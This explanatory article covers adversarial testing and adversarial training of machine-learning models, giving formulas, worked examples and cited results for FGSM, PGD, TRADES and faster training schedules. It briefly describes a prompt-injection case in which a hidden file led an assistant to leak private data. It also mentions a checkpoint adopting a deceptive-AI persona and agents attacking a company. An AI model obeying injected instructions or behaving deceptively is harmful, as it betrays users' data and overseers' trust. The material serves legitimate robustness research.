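# Adversarial testing during model training: how it is done, what it finds and how much robustness it adds

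## What is adversarial testing during training?

Adversarial testing during training is the practice of attacking a machine-learning model before its training ends. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Partway through, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint or snapshot, and gives it inputs that a person or a program has altered to make it fail. The developer records the failures and decides what to do with them.

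For an image classifier, the altered input might be a photograph with colour changes too small for a person to notice, and the failure is a wrong label. For a language model, it might be a request the model has learned to refuse, reworded until the model answers it. Adversarial testing during training has no single standard algorithm. Developers differ in which attacks they choose, how often they run them and whether they use the results to update the model's weights.

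In adversarial testing during training, developers run evasion attacks on their own model early enough to change it. This is easy to confuse with poisoning, an attack on the training process in which an outsider tampers with the training data or the weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates poisoning from evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and defines evasion as an outsider altering the inputs of a finished model.

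### Three uses of a failure

After finding a failure, a developer can record it, use it to choose or stop a training run, or train the model on it. Only the last of these is adversarial training.

Testing that only records results does not change the model's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the language models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests of snapshots from various points in training, some with broad safety training and some "helpful-only" versions without it. Different snapshots did best in different areas, so Anthropic took the cautious approach of including the scores from all of them in the report it used to choose safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of the same kinds of snapshot. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, also provides for capability evaluations both during development and before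 deployment. These evaluations mostly measure dangerous capabilities, in biology or hacking for instance, so they show when adversarial testing can happen better than they show how its attacks work.

Test results apply to the checkpoint that was tested. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 that sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research. Attacks can also be specific to one checkpoint. According to the thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), images that make one checkpoint of a multimodal model misbehave can fail against another checkpoint of the same model. If an old attack fails on new weights, the developer has therefore learned little unless an attack built against the new weights also fails.

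In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give an early example of using adversarial test results to decide how long to train a model. They were training a classifier of handwritten digits, and the usual rule was to stop once the error on a set of validation images had not fallen for 100 passes through the data. That error had levelled off, but the error on attacked versions of the images had not, so they used the latter to choose when to stop. They then retrained on the full data for that number of passes. Five such runs averaged 0.782% error on unaltered test digits.

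Companies also halt runs for safety reasons unrelated to altered inputs. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was delaying its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller runs and evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes these decisions to an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and to early signs that a coming model might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical.

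In the same digit experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues mixed attacked images into the training data and kept making new ones against the current weights. The runs they stopped by adversarial error were therefore also adversarial training, and the next section describes the algorithm. In a large company, the path from testing to training can be less direct. Specialists at Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 throughout finetuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, and passed their findings to the finetuning team, which improved later versions. This is adversarial training only if the team then adds the attacking inputs, or others generated against the model in the same way, to the training data. Putting a filter in front of the model would not be adversarial training.

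Developers can also use one failure for several purposes in turn. In July 2026 OpenAI described unwanted behaviour in a model built to work alone for very long periods. Existing evaluations had missed the behaviour, but monitoring found it while the model was in limited internal use. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring.

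### What a test has to specify

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong. If a classifier mislabels a photograph that happens to be blurred, that is an ordinary error. Whether an altered input counts as a fair test depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) insists on a threat model for scientific as well as practical reasons. Without one, the claim that a model is robust either could not be contradicted by any experiment or could be contradicted by every experiment.

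An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. The developer of a malware detector, for example, worries much more about malicious programs being classified as harmless than about the reverse. Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the weights, a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Developers have white-box access to every checkpoint and good reason to use it, because a model that is robust against an attacker who knows everything is also robust against one who knows less, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

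The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, it usually limits the change to any single colour value to 8/255, which means that each red, green and blue value of a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move up or down by up to 8. This covers only some of what real attackers do. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a model which fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. A model that withstands small changes may still fail under realistic ones. A size limit may not even be the right constraint, because an attacker who disguises malware can change as much of the program as they like as long as it still does its damage.

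Tests of a classifier measure its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and still labels 500 correctly after an attacker alters each image within the budget, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%.

The quantity that a tester would like to know is the average loss in the worst case. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For a model f, an input x with correct label y, and altered versions x′ within a distance ε of x, the worst-case loss is

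average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ of L(f(x′), y) ]

Robustness is hard to measure because testers usually cannot compute the maximum exactly for a neural network. Instead, they run an attack and take the worst input it finds. A better attack might find a worse input, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and it means little unless the attack is reported with it. Many researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so that their results are comparable. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses it, with 1,024 validation images for each model.

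For language models, the common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack gets the behaviour it seeks. A person or a program has to judge which attempts succeeded, and a judge that is too lenient or too strict changes the rate even when the model under attack stays the same. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and responses. JailbreakBench, a separate jailbreak benchmark presented in the same thesis, used another language model, Llama-3-70B, as the judge.

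Jailbreaks and prompt injections recur throughout the literature on attacks against language models. A jailbreak is a prompt, usually written by the user, that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads during a task, to divert it from what the user wants. VentureBeat credits Simon Willison with coining the term "prompt injection" in 2022 and describes a recent case. The security firm PromptArmor placed a file with hidden instructions in a folder that Anthropic's Cowork, an assistant that works on a user's documents, had permission to read, and the assistant sent private data to the attacker. The attack worked on Claude Haiku and on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. A later section explains how testers construct such inputs in text.

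### From a search to a formula

Attacks on learned classifiers go back at least to 2004, but the term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make the network give a chosen wrong label. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and every image they tried. They also trained a small digit classifier on a pool of adversarial examples that they kept refreshing. It misclassified fewer than 1.2% of clean test images, compared with about 1.3% for a network of the same size trained with the best standard technique. The search took too much computation to run at every step of a large training run.

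Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training already computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The same machinery can compute how the loss would change if each input value moved a little, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

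x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's weights. One backward pass through the network produces the whole perturbation and takes roughly as much compute as an ordinary training step.

The gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it, and in a deep network it can change direction well before the budget runs out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many smaller steps of size α and computing the gradient anew at each one:

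xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which for images means clipping any colour value that differs from the original by more than ε to the nearest value within ε. If ε is 8/255 and each step is 2/255, ten steps in one direction would change a colour value by 20/255, but clipping limits the change to 8/255.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated FGSM and PGD as weaker and stronger attempts to find the maximum inside the worst-case loss. To test PGD, they took individual images and restarted it from 100,000 random points within each image's budget. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do no better, but acknowledged that PGD might miss isolated inputs with much higher loss.

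### Why random noise is a weak test

A cheaper way to test a model would be to add random noise of the same size and count the errors. A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows how much this misses. It has three inputs and the weights 2, −3 and 1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and gives the correct answer whenever the total score is above zero. For one particular input the score is 0.5, and the attacker may change each value by at most ε = 0.1. The worst choice pushes every input against the sign of its weight:

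| Weight | Worst change to the input | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| −3 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6, from 0.5 to −0.1, and the classifier's answer flips. FGSM finds this change in one step because the classifier is linear, and the signs of the loss gradient here are the opposite of the signs of the weights.

If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.1, the three effects partly cancel. The typical shift (one standard deviation) is 0.1 × √(2² + 3² + 1²), or about 0.37, which leaves the answer correct. Only one of the eight possible outcomes, the one the attacker chooses, lowers the score by more than 0.5.

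With three inputs, random testing would soon produce that outcome. It is far less likely with a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 input values. If all the weights are equal in size, the worst-case shift grows with the number of inputs, while the typical random shift grows only with the square root of that number. The worst-case shift is therefore √3,072, or about 55, times the typical random one. The chance that random noise causes even a tenth of the worst-case shift is less than one in ten million.

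Real classifiers behave much as the arithmetic predicts. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM raised the error rate to 99% when it could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier compared random noise with adversarial changes on small neural networks. Random noise with a standard deviation equal to the full black-to-white range made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

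Random testing also cannot show whether a failure is rare or impossible. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing that failure. An attacker searches for such failures deliberately, and a developer who wants to find them before release has to do the same.

The linear example may explain only part of why deep networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this argument by computing exactly where a network's behaviour changes from one linear piece to the next. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, and FGSM directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did,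 which counts against the explanation. Szegedy and colleagues measured the gap between random and worst-case changes directly, so the evidence for that gap does not depend on the explanation being correct.

The same gap appears when random noise is added to training images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with each pixel's value randomly raised or lowered by the full budget. It still misclassified 86.2% of test images altered with FGSM, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network with no defence. A network trained on FGSM examples, regenerated against its current weights as it trained, misclassified 17.9% of such images.

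## How does adversarial training put an attack into every training step?

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has altered every input as harmfully as the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of { average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] }

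As before, θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, chosen from the set S that the threat model allows. For images, S usually contains the perturbations within the budget ε. The part in braces is the worst-case loss from the previous section. The outer minimum represents the developer's task of finding weights for which even the worst δ does little harm. The average should cover all the data the model might receive, but in practice developers use the training examples.

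If the loss is low for every δ in S, no attack that stays within S can succeed, whatever method it uses. Some networks are too small to reach such a low loss. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every image, although networks of that size could learn to classify unaltered images well. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss.

### One step of the algorithm

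For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps of 2/255 each. One training step then works like this:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Shift every colour value by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the shifted image, and move each colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
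4. Clip any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original.
5. Repeat the move and the clipping until the attack has taken seven steps. The weights stay fixed throughout.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels, and update the weights.

The next batch faces a new attack, computed against the updated weights. To see the clipping at work, take a single colour value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255. The budget allows anything from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start moves it to 123:

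| Attack step | Direction that raises the loss | After moving by 2 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | up | 127 | 127 |
| 3 | up | 129 | 128 |
| 4 | up | 130 | 128 |
| 5 | down | 126 | 126 |
| 6 | up | 128 | 128 |
| 7 | up | 130 | 128 |

The direction can change, as in step 5, because the attack computes a new gradient at each step and the other colour values have moved too. Seven steps can move a value by 14, nearly the full width of the allowed range.

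Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, because training revisits each image many times and PGD starts from a new random point each time.

### Why train on the worst input found?

The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it can change whenever they do. To find out how a weight update affects the worst-case loss, it might seem necessary to work out how the update would change the attack as well. Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, removes this need under certain conditions. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and a single perturbation δ* is the worst, then

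gradient of the worst-case loss = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

with δ* treated as a constant. The developer can run the attack, keep the altered image and train on it as if it were ordinary data.

The three-input linear classifier from the previous section shows why. If its first weight rises from 2 to 2.01, the worst changes to the inputs stay the same, because they depend only on the signs of the weights. The worst-case score therefore changes by 0.01 times the altered first input, the same amount the developer would calculate by holding the altered input fixed.

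Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Many contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so put kinks in the loss, and PGD may find only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that training almost never lands exactly on a kink. They added that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller set of perturbations, so training on it at least makes the network more robust to that set. In their experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

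Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues found a flaw in adversarial training that remains even when the attack finds the worst possible perturbation (*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, 2023). Mądry and colleagues had claimed that if several perturbations tie for worst, training on any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre and colleagues gave a counterexample in which doing so raises that loss, however small the update.

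A made-up case with two weights shows how this can happen. Perturbations A and B both give a loss of 1. Raising the first weight by one unit adds 2 to the loss under A and subtracts 1 from the loss under B. Raising the second weight by one unit adds 1 to both. A small update based on A alone lowers the first weight by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. The loss under A drops to 0.5, but the loss under B rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss increases. Lowering only the second weight by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

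Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that looks for updates of this shared kind. It takes a set of adversarial examples for the same input and searches for the best combination of their gradients, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training and the runs were more stable. Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledged that current theory cannot explain this. The support for training on a single worst input therefore comes more from experiments than from the theorem.

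A weak attack can also stop the weights from changing. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which the attack settles on the wrong point and the resulting gradient is zero, even though a more harmful input exists within the budget.

The network can also become robust to the training attack without becoming robust to others. Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. It classified 95.1% of FGSM-altered test images correctly, but none of those altered with PGD under the same budget. They found that FGSM can be good enough for training with smaller budgets, because the loss is often close to linear near the original image and the two attacks find similar inputs.

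### What the attack costs

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as a weight update does. Training with a K-step attack therefore takes K + 1 forward-backward passes per update. With seven attack steps, that is eight passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

Measured training times are slightly lower than the number of passes predicts. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) reported 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD training, about 6.9 times as long. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, two-step training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with a predicted three times. The extra computation matters most on large datasets. Shafahi and colleagues noted that two earlier projects on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, had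 used 53 and 128 GPUs.

"Free" adversarial training computes the attack with the backward pass that training already runs. That pass can produce gradients for both the weights and the input. The method uses the first to update the weights and the second to update the perturbation for the next step. To let the perturbation build up, it trains on the same batch several times in a row, and it runs correspondingly fewer epochs to keep the total number of weight updates the same. With eight repeats per batch, a schedule of 200 epochs becomes 25.

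This saving changes the attack in two ways. The weights change between attack steps, so each perturbation comes from a gradient computed with slightly older weights. The algorithm also carries the perturbation over to the next batch, so each new image starts with changes computed for a different one. Shafahi and colleagues found that repeating each batch many times sharply lowered clean accuracy even without an attack, although a few repeats had little effect. With eight repeats, free training took 785 minutes and gave about the same robust accuracy as their seven-step comparison model.

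Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because its perturbations did not start from zero. They returned to a single FGSM step but started it from a random perturbation. For a budget of 8/255, they used a step of 10/255 and then clipped the result to the budget. For example, a colour value that starts 3 above the original and moves up by 10 is clipped to 8 above, while one that starts 5 below ends 5 above and needs no clipping. The method needs one pass for the attack and another for the weight update, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

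| Method | Attack steps per weight update | Passes per weight update | Where the perturbation starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1 | no perturbation |
| PGD training, seven steps | 7 | 8 | random point |
| Free training | 1 | 1 | previous perturbation |
| Fast training | 1 | 2 | random point |

Free training needs fewer passes per update than fast training, but Wong and colleagues found it slower overall because it needed more updates. They used the same general speed-ups for fast, free and seven-step PGD training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. On CIFAR-10, fast training took 12 minutes, free training 21 and PGD training 69. The original PGD model had taken 4,966 minutes, though with a different network. Switching from seven-step PGD to the fast attack shortened training by a factor of less than six, so most of the fall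 from days to minutes came from other changes.

A random start helps because it makes the final perturbation smaller on average, with some values ending up inside the budget instead of at its edge. The gradient describes the loss better over shorter distances, so a single step is more accurate. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) concludes that the variety a random start adds to the attacks is not crucial. Even with a random start, one-step training can suddenly lose its robustness to PGD if the step size is badly chosen or the budget is larger.

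### Adding clean images to the loss

Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images. Others, beginning with Goodfellow and colleagues, kept clean images in the loss as well:

α · L(f(x′), y) + (1 − α) · L(f(x), y)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacked images count. Mixing can also save computation if the developer attacks only part of each batch. With seven attack steps, an attacked image needs eight passes and a clean one needs one, so attacking half the batch lowers the average to 4.5 passes per image. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) trains on such a mixture with a one-step attack, using two passes per attacked image and one per clean image.

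A mixed loss does not necessarily preserve clean accuracy. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 model with a mixed loss. Compared with the model from Mądry and colleagues, theirs was about two percentage points less accurate on clean images and about one point less accurate under attack.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a loss called TRADES that treats mistakes and instability separately. They began by dividing a classifier's errors under attack into two groups:

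robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker can push across the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. A model with 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy has a robust error of 50%, made up of 10% natural error and 40% boundary error.

Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every time the number grows by ε. A classifier that follows every switch makes no natural errors. But every input is within ε of one with the other label, so an attacker can always make this classifier fail. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and an attacker cannot increase its error rate.

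TRADES has one term for each kind of error. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the second term with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x′) ‖ f(x) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the model's predictions on the clean image with its predictions on an altered version, without using the correct label. A larger β puts more weight on keeping those predictions similar.

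Two made-up images in a two-class problem show the difference from the objective of Mądry and colleagues. The model gives image A's correct label a probability of 0.9, but the worst perturbation lowers it to 0.3. It gives image B's correct label a probability of 0.3, and no allowed perturbation changes that.

| | Loss on the attacked image | TRADES: loss on the clean image | TRADES: KL divergence |
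|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1.20 | 0.11 | 1.03 |
| Image B | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |

The min-max objective gives both images the same loss. With β = 5, TRADES gives image A a loss of 5.27 and image B a loss of 1.20, so it penalises image A's unstable prediction much more heavily.

The attack inside the training loop also changes, and now searches for the input whose predictions differ most from those on the clean image. It can't start from the clean image, because the divergence there is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and doesn't show which way to change the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore began by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 colour scale. The second term needs no labels, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled images.

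Zhang and colleagues varied β, which they wrote as 1/λ, when training a small CIFAR-10 network. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. TRADES can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that later researchers found some settings cause gradient masking, in which attacks can no longer follow gradients to harmful inputs that still exist.

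### What the strongest models use

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 98 models, all published between 2018 and 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a model by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place, so the leading training method is about two years old.

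*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) sets out that recipe, which uses ten PGD steps of 2/255 and the TRADES loss with β = 5. The inner attack is almost the same as the one from 2017, with three more steps. Much of what is new is outside the attack. The training data include synthetic images from generative models, and the developers average the weights during training. The ninth-ranked model, by Cui and colleagues, uses a reworked version of the KL term.

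Researchers still use methods that need less computation when they have little computing power or need many robust models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, uses free training for its robust models. Researchers also have not settled how large the perturbations should be. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the perturbation size for training images near the decision boundary had very little effect on robustness, which suggests that the size may not need to be the same for every image.

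## Can attacks be introduced later in training, or only at intervals?

Full adversarial training runs an attack on every batch in every epoch. A developer can use less compute by training normally at first and introducing attacks later, by starting with weak attacks, by attacking only some of the images in each batch, or by adding a short phase of adversarial training to a finished model.

If an ordinary epoch costs one unit, 100 epochs of full adversarial training with a seven-step attack cost 800, at eight passes per update. Seventy ordinary epochs followed by 30 adversarial ones cost 70 + 30 × 8 = 310 units, or 39% as much. The same arithmetic gives a rough price for the other schedules:

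| Schedule | Calculation | Units | Share of full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks throughout | 100 × 8 | 800 | 100% |
| 20 ordinary epochs, then 80 adversarial | 20 + 80 × 8 | 660 | 82.5% |
| 70 ordinary epochs, then 30 adversarial | 70 + 30 × 8 | 310 | 39% |
| Attack grows from zero to seven steps in equal stages | 100 × 4.5 | 450 | 56% |
| Attacks on a quarter of each batch, clean loss on all of it | 100 × (1 + 0.25 × 8) | 300 | 37.5% |
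| 100 ordinary epochs, then 10 adversarial | 100 + 10 × 8 | 180 | 22.5% |

A developer who already has the trained model pays only 80 units for the last schedule.

### Switching from ordinary to adversarial training

Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, called their version delayed adversarial training. The developer picks a switch epoch, trains on clean images until then, and attacks every batch with PGD afterwards. The switch can also happen automatically, after the first epoch whose training loss is within a set percentage of the average over a window of earlier epochs. With a threshold of 5% and an average of 0.40, for example, training would switch after an epoch with a loss between 0.38 and 0.42. A loss that has levelled off suggests that the weights have begun to settle.

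The main test of delayed adversarial training used CIFAR-10, a large network, 155 epochs and a ten-step attack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Full adversarial training took 14.7 hours and the delayed version took 7.8, which implies a switch from clean to adversarial training at around epoch 85. Against the same attack, the delayed model had a robust accuracy of 49.7%, compared with 48.5% for full adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 86.8%. On a smaller network, the delayed model's robust accuracy was almost the same as with full adversarial training (41.1% compared with 41.0%), and its clean accuracy was slightly lower (74.4% compared with 75.2%).

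Gupta and colleagues also tried PGD with up to 100 steps and with larger budgets, and the two kinds of model were about equally robust. They did not use AutoAttack, but they did attack the delayed model with images made against separately trained copies of the network. Those images lowered its accuracy less than direct PGD did. If gradient masking had been blocking the direct attack, they might well have lowered it more.

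Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, trained for 20 ordinary epochs and then 80 adversarial ones with 20-step PGD, and they did test with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, this late start gave 72.97% clean accuracy and 36.21% robust accuracy, compared with 70.16% and 36.23% for 100 adversarial epochs. In two further CIFAR-10 comparisons of the same methods, the late start's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.5 and 0.9 points higher. The robust accuracy of full adversarial training varied by about half a point across the three comparisons, so these differences are hard to distinguish from chance. On CIFAR-100, the late start gained 1.8 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.4 points of robust accuracy.

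Replacing 20 of the 100 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones shortened training by a modest 17%. An adversarial epoch took 123.85 seconds and an ordinary one took 19.25 seconds.

The full adversarial training in this comparison was also weak. *SAT* (Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner, 2020) reports 45.19% for full adversarial training of a 20-layer network on the same dataset, with the same budget and test. A late start may therefore add less clean accuracy when full adversarial training is well tuned.

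Wang and colleagues then varied the switch point and kept the total at 100 epochs. They did not specify the attack behind the robust accuracies in this experiment:

| Ordinary epochs | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 67.5 | 68.41 | 68.41 | 68.14 | 67.14 | 64.02 | 62.1 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 40.13 | 40.42 | 40.17 | 40.13 | 39.11 | 36.8 | 35.06 |

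Up to 30 ordinary epochs did not reduce accuracy, but 60 lowered robust accuracy by five points and clean accuracy by about as much. On these figures, the schedule with 70 ordinary epochs would lose too much accuracy to be worthwhile. Yet Gupta and colleagues switched to adversarial training more than halfway through their run without losing accuracy.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, could explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues kept it constant for 100 epochs and then cut it to a tenth. Switching to adversarial training at any of the points they tried before the cut, from epoch 55 to epoch 85, worked better than using it throughout, but switching at epoch 102 or 120 worked worse. Wang and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve, to about 79% of its starting value by epoch 30 and about 35% by epoch 60. A network first trained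 on attacks when its learning rate is low may not be able to change enough. But switching later also left fewer adversarial epochs, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

### Are early attacks wasted or harmful?

Early attacks could be wasted because the weights they target will soon change. Gupta and colleagues tested this by attacking a network that had gone through full adversarial training with adversarial examples made against its own earlier checkpoints. The network classified examples from the first epochs about as accurately as unaltered images. Examples from later checkpoints caused more errors, with a sharp increase for checkpoints saved after the first cut in the learning rate.

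This test alone does not prove that the early attacks were useless, because a finished network also classifies most of its clean training images easily, and it needed those to learn. The stronger evidence is that developers can replace the early attacks with clean images and get about the same robustness. In the runs by Gupta and colleagues, robust accuracy was almost zero before the switch to adversarial training, then rose much faster than it did when the network was trained on attacks from the start. Wang and colleagues saw most of the catching up within about five epochs. They think ordinary training has by then taught the network useful features such as edges and textures, which adversarial training only has to adjust.

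There is also a mathematical argument for starting with ordinary training and adding attacks later, but it assumes that the error rate in the final round is no higher than the average over all rounds. That assumption can fail on this schedule because the ordinary rounds are easier and pull the average down. For example, if 20 ordinary rounds had an error rate of 10% and 80 adversarial rounds had one of 60%, the average would be 50%, below the final 60%.

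The clearest evidence that early attacks can do harm comes from large budgets. Sitawarin and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 45% of the range from black to white. Full adversarial training produced a network that gave the same answer for every digit, so its accuracy was 11.22% both on clean images and under attack. Changing the optimiser, learning rate or random seed did not fix this at any budget of 35% or more. When they gradually made the attack harder during training, the network reached 97.87% accuracy on clean images and 58.50% under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same collapse in networks that were too small.

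Full adversarial training did not collapse on MNIST with a budget of 30%, and it does not usually collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. So at the usual budgets, early strong attacks seem to waste computation more than they damage the network.

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) suspected a different harm, that strong attacks from the start make the network overfit to them. In their runs of full adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaked at about 45% and then fell, while robust accuracy on training images kept rising. But this decline comes later in the run, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that full adversarial training is hard to beat if the developer stops it before then. Overfitting is therefore at least as good a reason to end the attacks earlier as to start them later.

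### Starting with weaker attacks

In curriculum adversarial training, the developer makes the attack stronger as the network improves. For CIFAR-10, Cai and colleagues divided training into lessons numbered zero to seven and used the lesson number as the number of PGD steps, so lesson zero uses clean images. After each epoch, the program measures the share of validation images that the network still classifies correctly under every attack used so far. When this share has not risen for ten epochs, the program restores the best weights from the lesson and adds an attack step.

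They tested the result with a wide set of attacks, including PGD with up to 100 steps, and counted an image as correct only if every attack failed. The curriculum alone did worse than full adversarial training. It did much better once they added batch mixing, which puts examples from all the earlier lessons into each batch, and quantisation, which rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels before the network receives the image.

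| Training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full adversarial training | 45.39% |
| Full adversarial training with quantisation | 46.27% |
| Curriculum alone | 41.09% |
| Curriculum with batch mixing | 2.85% |
| Curriculum with quantisation | 62.78% |
| Curriculum with both | 65.93% |

The 65.93% is probably too high, because a small change in a colour value usually leaves the rounded value the same. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD has little to follow. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the defence obstructed gradient-based attacks in this way. For clean accuracy, Cai and colleagues compared the curriculum only with ordinary training. The curriculum with both additions reached 88.49%, and ordinary training reached 94.31%.

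Wang and colleagues later used AutoAttack to test curriculum training. It had 34.61% robust accuracy and 73.02% clean accuracy, compared with 35.70% and 71.03% for full adversarial training. They also question whether it saves time. Many of the attacks have fewer steps, which is why *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) credits curricula with shorter training. But the program also has to attack the validation images after every epoch, and it discards the epochs it trained while waiting for an improvement.

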